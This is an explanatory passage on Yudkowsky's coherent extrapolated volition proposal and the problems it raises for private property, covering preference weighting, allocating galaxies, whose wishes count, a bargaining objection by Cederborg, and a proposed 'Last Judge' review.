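Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should settle such questions by acting on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, rather than leaving its makers to decide them. This volition is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A would not help him, because he really wants the diamond. The AI would work out the wishes of everyone alive in this way and act where they agreed strongly enough. It would consider how firm and clear each preference was as well as how many people held it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a firm one held by 10%. According to Arbital, doing this is much too hard for anyone's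 first attempt at such an AI.

The proposal does not guarantee private property. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed, though, that whatever replaced the design would include a bill of rights. He listed the end of private property as one change that might shock people today. He also worried about the opposite result, in which a selfish majority let owners of computing power torture captive minds. He had meant the Sysop to prevent that danger.

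Some questions about property look easy for this method, such as whether someone may drive a farmer off her land without a good reason. On reflection, nearly everyone might agree that nobody should. They are much less likely to agree about who should have the Andromeda galaxy. Arbital recommends that the AI leave things alone where people's wishes diverge, as with pizza toppings. That works for toppings because my choice does not limit yours. But the AI cannot avoid allocating a galaxy by leaving it alone, because then either nobody may use it or the first to arrive gets it.

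The result also depends on whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would give programmers no larger vote than anyone else. A commenter on Arbital asked what a fair-minded world dictator should do, and thought people could justifiably object both to redistributing wealth equally and to leaving it as it was. Commenters on *Moral Alignment*, a post about whether AI should serve all sentient beings, disagreed about equal votes. One considered them the simplest arrangement that rivals could accept before they started fighting, while another expected any real bargain to favour heads of state and employees of AI companies. The essay *CEV* objects that any choice of whose minds to include is arbitrary, which makes the result arbitrary too. Even so, weighting votes by wealth would be a poor way to decide how wealth should be distributed.

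Another difficulty is that people might not agree. Bostrom once proposed a model of bargaining in which each party would have a chance of becoming dictator if the talks failed. In a 2023 addition to Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted an objection to this from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose one person in 100 sincerely wants to make everyone else miserable, and the misery would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For the others, failed talks have an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would do better to give that person everything in exchange for being left unharmed. The threat would disappear if each person could fall back on a share that nobody else could touch. People might therefore need something like private property during the talks about whether to keep it.

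Yudkowsky nevertheless opposed starting with fixed individual shares, because a collective decision could create individual rights later, whereas mistakes in a fixed division of rights would be permanent. He considered having a "Last Judge" review the predicted outcome and either allow or stop it. A judge who saw a world without private property would have to decide whether the machine had made a mistake or people had outgrown owning things.
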